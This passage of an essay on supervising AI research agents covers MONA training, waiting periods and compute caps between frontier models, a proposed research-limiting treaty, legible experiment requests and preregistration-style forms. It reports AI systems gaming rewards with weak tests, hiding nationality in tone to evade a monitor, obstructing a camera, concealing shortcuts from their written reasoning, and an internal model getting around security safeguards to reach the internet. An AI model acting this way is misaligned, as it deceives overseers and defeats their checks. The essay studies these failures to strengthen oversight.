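Here *s*ᵢ is the situation at step *i*, *π* is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), *r*ᵢ is the reward at that step, and *T* is the last step. The discount *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Because the sum includes later rewards, a large reward at the end reinforces every action that led to it, even if no one understands why those actions worked.

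MONA removes the later rewards and puts a forecast in their place:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \right)$$

The term *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward. The approval term, *r*ᴬ, is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

Suppose a research agent must choose between an ordinary experiment and a strange one. An overseer reads both proposals and scores the ordinary one 0.6 and the strange one 0.2. The ordinary experiment would lead to a reward of 0.5 at the next step, and the strange one to a reward of 1.0. Ordinary training with no discounting adds these rewards to the scores and reinforces the strange experiment, which totals 1.2 against 1.1. MONA leaves out the next step's reward, so it reinforces the ordinary experiment. If the strange experiment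 worked by corrupting the next measurement, MONA has prevented cheating without the overseer having to detect it, but MONA would also reject the experiment if it were a brilliant idea that the overseer had scored too low.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the current situation, the immediate reward and the approval, but not later situations or rewards. An agent trained in the ordinary way has an incentive to influence all of them. The MONA agent can therefore still gain by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good.

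The researchers tested MONA in three settings where an agent could exploit its reward over several steps. In the first, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, but nobody checked whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did poorly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code.

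In the second, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor detected almost none of this. The MONA model scored about as well as a model could without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no real difference to its decisions.

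The third was a simple grid game. An agent had to push one block into a hole monitored by a camera, and the game ended when the camera detected a block going in. An agent trained to look far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera, then pushed both blocks in for a double reward, but the MONA agent didn't do this. The researchers also added errors to the overseer's forecasts in this game. Larger errors made the MONA agent less reliable, but training it to look a few steps further ahead could restore good performance without bringing back the cheating.

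The protection depends on how the overseer decides on approval. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model used the summary to make the decision. The agent went back to encoding nationality because that improved the outcomes. If reviewers' scores for staged experiments also train the agent, they can use the results of one stage to judge the next proposal, but they shouldn't go back and raise the first proposal's score because it turned out well.

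MONA limits how well an agent can perform. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because a human overseer wouldn't have approved it. The researchers developed MONA for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for current ones, where they would increase monitoring first. They also note that it doesn't prevent cheating within a single step or remove bad aims that an agent has acquired in some other way.

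These limits make the size of a step important. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step the largest unit that an overseer can evaluate accurately, which is also a good rule for sizing a batch of experiments.

Later work has begun to study how approval should be determined. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the grid game, confirms the original contrast between the two kinds of training, and adds several ways for software to learn the approval score. It addresses how far approval can draw on outcomes before MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again, a question the original paper left open. A grid game can show where that might happen, but it is very different from a laboratory.

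### Waiting periods between AI models

AI companies use their models to help develop the next ones, so each new model can count as a stage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies should improve capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace development at the frontier. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

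*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a proposal for a speed limit under which a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the wait may grow longer, and that Anthropic has separately delayed the start of training its next generation by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

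The 14-day wait alone requires a stop but sets no conditions for continuing, because it ends on a fixed date whatever the tests find. Amodei's other proposals would fill some of the gaps. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and the government could block either step if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how such a rule might operate. A developer would send an auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights. It could then use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. The fingerprint would prove which version had waited. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident.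 The developer could keep training in the meantime, because a rule that blocked training would encourage it to submit fewer versions for testing. annawang also expects the wait to need lengthening, since some problems in more capable models, such as those that involve memory or large groups of agents, take longer to appear.

Forecasters have estimated how much these waits would slow AI development. Lifland's figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model.

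| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Because both sets of estimates rely on one model, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, and Lifland calls the uncertainty high. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They contrast these delays with the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing might provide. For the six-week training delay, Lifland gives a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. In general, a stop delays research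 only to the extent that the research depends on what the stop withholds.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days wholly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85. Even if AI takes six more model generations to reach a critical level, which he considers optimistic, six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days.

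Lifland wants a pause followed by negotiations with China, but supports the waiting period as a first step and thinks even the 14-day version is useful practice. That seems right for oversight, because even if a short wait may hardly delay dangerous AI, it gives people two weeks to examine a model before it helps design its successor. It is unclear how much they could learn in that time.

A limit on computing time would restrict how many tests researchers can run, while a waiting period would make them stop between stages. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies spend no more than 15% of their computing on capabilities research, verified by independent auditors. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by a year, which they still expect to be too little. elifland and romeo (2026),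 in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge the cap about as good as a waiting period or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

Competition discourages both measures. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet, and that both companies acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. A national law would apply the same rule to American companies, but not to Chinese ones. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI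 computing power as China. Lifland doubts that such a slowdown would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead, and so probably requires an international agreement.

### Limits on research in a proposed treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the institute propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit both the size of training runs and research into better methods.

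The rules for training depend on the total number of arithmetic operations in a run. The agreement would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, a level some models had passed by 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

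If only computing were limited, the limits would gradually lose their effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run at the lower threshold could match what a run at the upper threshold achieves today, without needing approval. A sudden advance could weaken the limits faster. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing required by a factor of 7.2. Entirely different approaches to AI might need far less computing from the start.

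The proposal would therefore prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, while allowing narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would check that approved training runs used only methods from an agreed list. A new method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They also accept that the agreement would mean losing some of AI's benefits and the United States' lead, and would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

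Scher and colleagues propose a stop that could last for decades, with conditions for resuming but no set date. The conditions might include a record of several years of solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. They say governments don't yet have the political will for the full agreement, so they would introduce it in stages too, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

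Because research can consist largely of thinking, monitoring computers would not be enough to enforce the ban. Scher and colleagues would rely partly on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, which they consider practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. This argument assumes the researchers are human. Scher and colleagues want the halt to come before AI can automate AI research, because afterwards governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would require more invasive measures.

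## Making the purpose of an experiment readable

Pausing research between stages achieves little if the reviewer can't tell what the next experiment is for. An experiment is legible if an informed reviewer can tell from it what question the agent is asking and what each answer would lead to. Robotics and AI planning both have exact definitions of legibility that apply fairly well to experiment requests.

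### Legible and predictable actions

Suppose a robot arm is about to pick up one of two cups close together. A straight reach is the most efficient motion, but an observer can't tell which cup the arm will take until it has almost arrived. If the arm first swings a little away from the wrong cup, the observer can tell much sooner.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish predictable motion, which matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, from legible motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it early. The straight reach is predictable but not very legible. Their experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict.

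*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the usual formula for legibility:

$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(g^* \mid \xi_{0 \to t})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}$$

*ξ* is the whole motion, *T* is how long it takes, and *g*\* is the robot's actual goal. *P* is the probability the observer gives to that goal after watching until time *t*. The weight *f*(*t*) is larger earlier in the motion, so a motion scores well if the observer quickly becomes confident of that goal.

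*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) calculates *P* by assuming that the observer expects the robot to be efficient. In a simplified version, a goal becomes less plausible the more the motion so far has lengthened the trip to it. If the arm's swing has lengthened the trip to the red cup by one unit more than the trip to the green one, an observer who started out undecided would now favour green by odds of *e* to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 73%.

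An experiment request is legible, meaning that it reveals the agent's aim, when an agent with any other aim would have no reason to make it. The greenhouse agent's soil analysis is predictable but not legible, because an agent pursuing crop weight would request it too. A tasting reveals much more about the agent's aim, because it would waste the time of an agent pursuing crop weight.

Agents shouldn't overdo this. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) found in *Generating Legible Motion* that exaggerating a robot's motion made it more legible only up to a point. Beyond that, observers became confused and less confident about what the robot intended. An agent that ordered extra tastings just to show its interest in flavour would waste tomatoes and probably confuse its reviewer in the same way.

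Legibility also affects how people supervise. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), earlier studies found that people give more informative feedback to robots that move legibly and trust them more. A laboratory wants the better feedback, but the extra trust is less clearly good because an agent can be easy to read and still be wrong.

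### How long two aims can look the same

A laboratory can also make agents' aims easier to tell apart by changing which tests it offers. Keren, Gal and Karpas began this line of work, called goal recognition design, in 2014. Their measure is worst-case distinctiveness, which *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) describes as the largest number of steps an agent can take before revealing its goal. For two goals *G*′ and *G*″, with sets of plans Π′ and Π″, it is

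$$wcd(G', G'') = \max \{\, |\pi| : \pi \text{ begins a plan in } \Pi' \text{ and a plan in } \Pi'' \,\}$$

where |*π*| is the number of actions in the sequence *π*. With more than two goals, the figure for the whole environment is the largest for any pair. Despite the name, a high number is bad for the reviewer.

Suppose the greenhouse company's laboratory offers a fruit panel that measures sugar, acid, weight and diameter together. An agent pursuing flavour and an agent pursuing weight both ask for a soil analysis and then the panel. The first agent then asks for a tasting, and the second asks for a trial of the total crop. The worst-case distinctiveness is 2 because their first two requests are identical.

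Now the laboratory splits the panel into a flavour panel (sugar and acid) and a size panel (weight and diameter). The two campaigns differ from the second request onward, and the worst-case distinctiveness falls to 1. An agent that needs only one kind of measurement still orders one panel. But some agents pursuing flavour have a good reason to measure size too, perhaps to check that a dry finish doesn't ruin the crop. If 30 of 100 campaigns need both, the laboratory runs 130 panels instead of 100. For those 30, the split makes the aim clearer only if the agent asks for the flavour panel first.

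Changing the order of the requests can achieve more, and may need no extra tests. The table compares three ways of running the flavour campaign. The legibility scores assume that the reviewer is undecided between the two aims until a request distinguishes them, and 90% sure of the right one afterwards. The three requests have weights of 3, 2 and 1.

| Flavour campaign | Requests that look the same under both aims | Legibility | Possible extra test |
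|---|---|---|---|
| Soil analysis, full panel, tasting | 2 | 0.57 | None |
| Soil analysis, flavour panel, tasting | 1 | 0.70 | A size panel, if the agent needs both |
| Tasting, soil analysis, full panel | 0 | 0.90 | A second tasting, if the soil needs changing |

These changes are attractive because the laboratory makes them, so they don't depend on the agent's honesty, but the laboratory still has to predict how the agent will behave. The formula compares known sets of plans, and a real agent may depart from them by planning badly or ordering every panel out of habit. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* deals with imperfect planners by working out the path a particular agent would take to each goal and counting the opening steps those paths share.

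Sometimes a reviewer needs to know the agent's route as well as its goal, for instance when one way of making a chemical is much more dangerous than another. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) defines a stricter measure for this, the longest opening sequence of actions that any two plans share. Other decisions need less certainty. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a version of legibility in which up to *j* goals may remain possible, and which allows for an observer who sees the agent's actions imperfectly. A laboratory could accept several possible aims behind a soil analysis but insist on knowing the exact aim before anybody makes a new molecule.

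### A form for requesting experiments

A research agent can write down what its tests are for, which is simpler than arranging them in an order that reveals their purpose. A useful request form would have six entries: the question, the rival hypotheses, the predicted results with their probabilities, the action that each result would lead to, the reason a simpler test won't do, and who will hold the data.

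Here is the form for the greenhouse agent's test of drought tolerance. As before, steady watering scores 6 for taste, and the dry finish scores 9 or 2 depending on the answer.

| Entry | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Question | Does this variety tolerate three weeks with little water before harvest? |
| Rival hypotheses | It does (50%), or it doesn't (50%) |
| Why a simpler test won't do | The leaf test could move the estimate only to 45% or 55%, and steady watering would be the better choice at both |
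| Who will hold the data | The greenhouse manager. The agent may use them for this decision only |

The test uses six plants, and the agent predicts how many will wilt:

| Result | Chance if the variety is tolerant | Chance if it isn't | Overall chance | What the agent will do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 plants wilt | 80% | 5% | 42.5% | Recommend the dry finish |
| 2 to 4 wilt | 15% | 15% | 15% | Request a second trial with 12 plants |
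| 5 or 6 wilt | 5% | 80% | 42.5% | Recommend steady watering |

Before approving this test, the reviewer can check that the second and third columns differ sharply, so the test can distinguish the hypotheses, and that the last column lists different actions, so the result matters. The reviewer can also estimate the test's value from the agent's figures. If the agent recommended the dry finish after the first result and steady watering after the other two, it could expect a taste score of 7.1, compared with 6 without the test. A reviewer who knows how much six plants cost can judge whether the extra 1.1 points justify the expense.

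The column of actions matters even when the agent's aim is obvious. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) notes that a robot with a legible goal can still violate people's expectations by replanning abruptly. Reviewers should therefore reject vague entries in this column, such as "investigate further". The entry about data matters because people can use the same measurements for other purposes, as with Ginkgo's plates.

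An agent needs one form per purpose rather than one per sample. The 1,450 DNA strands in the aptamer order would probably need only a few forms, while the training run that combined ten unrelated experiments would need ten.

### Checking the form against what happens

After the test, the reviewer can score the predictions. A common method is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability of each result and what happened, counting 1 for the result that occurred and 0 for the others. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. If one plant wilts, the agent's score is

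$$(0.425 - 1)^2 + (0.15 - 0)^2 + (0.425 - 0)^2 \approx 0.53$$

Giving each result an equal probability would have scored 0.67. The agent did only slightly better because it didn't know what would happen, which was the reason for the test. Reviewers shouldn't demand very low scores, since an agent could get them by requesting only tests with obvious results.

The Brier score is useful because an agent can't expect to improve its score by misstating its beliefs. If it believes that the results have probabilities *pᵢ* but writes down *qᵢ*, its expected score is

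$$\mathbb{E}[B] = \sum_i p_i(1 - p_i) + \sum_i (q_i - p_i)^2$$

The first sum depends only on how uncertain the agent is, and the second is zero only when the agent writes what it believes. For example, an agent that is 70% sure of one of two results has an expected score of 0.42 if it writes 70%. If it writes 95% to make its plan look more convincing, its expected score worsens to 0.545.

Reviewers can learn very little from one form, so they should look at many together. If an agent has given 25 results a probability of 80% each, about 20 should have happened, though the number would usually vary between 16 and 24 by chance. If only 14 happened, the agent is overconfident, and reviewers should discount its other claims too.

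The reviewer then compares the agent's next request with the table. If one plant wilted, the agent should recommend the dry finish. If it asks for a trial of fruit weight instead, the reviewer can see, without guessing at its motives, that it has departed from its stated plan. The agent may have a good reason, such as an unexpected disease in the dry plants, and can give it in an amendment.

The main strength of the action column is that it limits what the agent does next, whether or not the agent's stated reasons are its real ones. An agent with the wrong aim might follow the table perfectly, but it would then be doing what the reviewer read and approved. For example, an agent that secretly prefers heavy tomatoes does little harm as long as it recommends watering schedules based on flavour, as its forms say it will.

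### What preregistration has achieved in human science

Scientists already use a similar method on their own work. In preregistration, researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data, so that they can't quietly change their hypotheses to fit the results. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan before the study and agrees to publish the paper whatever the result.

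*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides the best-known evidence from medicine. It covers 55 large trials of heart disease treatments, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main measure. Of the 25 published after 2000, when researchers had to declare that measure in advance, only 2 (8%) did. Other things changed over the same period, including the standard care given to comparison groups, so preregistration may not explain the whole drop.

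*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 registered reports. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Part of the gap may exist because many of the registered reports were attempts to replicate earlier findings. But a success rate of 96% is hard to believe in a field where many studies are small, and selective publication or flexible analysis probably explains much of it.

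Preregistration without that review seems to do less. *Preregistration in Practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that weren't preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but their share of positive results was not significantly lower.

One likely reason is that researchers often depart from their plans. *Comparing Dream to Reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked 27 preregistered studies in a leading psychology journal and found only two without deviations. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its deviations and nine disclosed none. In medicine, *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 trials in five leading journals against their registered outcomes. It found that 58 had discrepancies serious enough for a letter of correction, and the journals published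 only 23 of the letters.

Vague plans are another problem. *Ensuring the Quality and Specificity of Preregistrations* (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2020) found that detailed templates restricted researchers' later choices more than open-ended ones did, although neither kind restricted them completely. People who read the same preregistration agreed only 14% of the time on how many hypotheses it contained.

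For research agents, too, a form on file does little by itself. Someone has to review it before the experiment and compare it with the results afterwards. Approval of the next stage also shouldn't depend on a positive result, because that would give the agent the same reason to skew its analysis that journals have given human researchers.

There is much less evidence about agents. The nearest examples are the numerical predictions in TasteVal and GPT-5's notebook entries at Ginkgo. Zitnik describes the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as still often anecdotal.

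Software for recording what an agent actually ran is more developed than software for recording an experiment's purpose. Thareja and colleagues' system for scientific computing turns the state of each computation into a stream of events that both people and agents use. A reviewer could check such a stream to see whether an agent had run the test named on its form, and how many times, without relying on the agent's account. Thareja and colleagues use "legible" to describe computing facilities that agents can read, rather than experiments that people can read. Their case studies test whether the system works as designed, not whether it helps reviewers.

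### Reasons written to please

The main objection to this is that an agent can write whatever a reviewer wants to read. Even without pressure to do so, AI models often leave out their real reasons. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) examined cases where models used hints about the answers that researchers had added to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are old now, but AISI's tests suggest that written reasoning has become less dependable since.

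Rewarding agents for acceptable reasoning can make this worse, as Google found by accident. Dragan, who worked on legible robots, now works on AI safety at Google. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, unintentionally, to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means a way of earning the reward without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

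| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Wording about shortcuts in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have thought it was improving. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them without mentioning it in its reasoning. If shortcuts became more common at the same rate as the signs of them in the solutions, it took 126 by the end, about 46 of them without mentioning it. The number of hidden shortcuts would then have roughly quadrupled, while the number the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to about 80.

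This was a small run and not part of any model Google released. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model's wording about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

*CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that a small amount of this pressure improved its agents' behaviour, but that with too much they kept taking shortcuts and hid their intentions. It suggests that developers may have to accept somewhat worse performance to keep the reasoning readable. A forum post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, describes cases where Anthropic applied this pressure by accident. It warns that people could then mistake deliberate misbehaviour for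 an honest error, and that later models trained on the affected reasoning could partly inherit the habit of hiding things.

Google's accident concerned a model's private reasoning, whereas a request form is written for other people to read, so the parallel isn't exact. But the danger is similar, because if an agent is rewarded in training for forms that reviewers like, it will learn to write to their preferences.

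Checking the agent's predictions and later actions is more reliable than judging its explanation. A persuasive explanation may convince the reviewer that the variety tolerates drought, but it won't affect whether the plants wilt. If the agent writes false probabilities, it can expect a worse score, and if it writes false intentions, its next request won't match what it wrote in the table. An agent could still give honest predictions while misleading the reviewer about why it wants to know the result. The reviewer should therefore give the explanation less weight than the rest of the form and never use it to reward the agent.

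This protection also depends on who takes the measurements. It should be someone other than the agent, because an agent that controls both the prediction and the measurement can make them agree. Laboratories should also be wary of using the scores to train the agent, since this would favour easy tests with predictable results, and perhaps forms that describe actions so broadly that nothing could violate them. Using the scores to decide how closely people supervise the agent is safer, although an agent that knows this still has some reason to choose easy tests.

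### Exploratory work and ideas beyond the reviewer

The form works least well when an agent is exploring. Early in a project, the agent may not know what results are possible, let alone how likely they are. It could add a row for "anything else", and an honest agent might give that row a probability of 60%. The reviewer could then see that the work is exploratory. But the agent can't say what it would do after a result it hasn't imagined, so if that most likely outcome occurs, the reviewer will have no planned action to compare with the agent's next request.

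A laboratory can still limit the materials for exploratory work and require a review whenever something unexpected turns up. It can then ask the agent to treat any discovery as a hypothesis and test it with a new form. It shouldn't count surprises against the agent, because that would give the agent a reason to stick to familiar questions, and some of the most valuable results in science were unexpected.

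Ideas beyond the reviewer's understanding are a harder case. Predictions have an advantage over explanations here, because people can score them without following the reasoning behind them. Most of us can tell whether a weather forecaster is reliable without knowing any meteorology. But accurate predictions show only that the agent understands what it is studying, not that its next action is safe or that it has the right aim. If the table lists a compound that the agent will make, and the reviewer has no idea what the compound does, a correct prediction of its melting point doesn't help the reviewer much.

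The reviewer can ask the agent to extend its predictions to something a person can judge, such as whether the compound kills cells in a dish, and have someone test that prediction first. This won't always work, because the reviewer may not know to ask about the important effects. When the agent can't connect its plan to any consequence that people understand, the cautious choice is to approve a much smaller step or none. Like MONA, that policy would sometimes rule out a brilliant idea.
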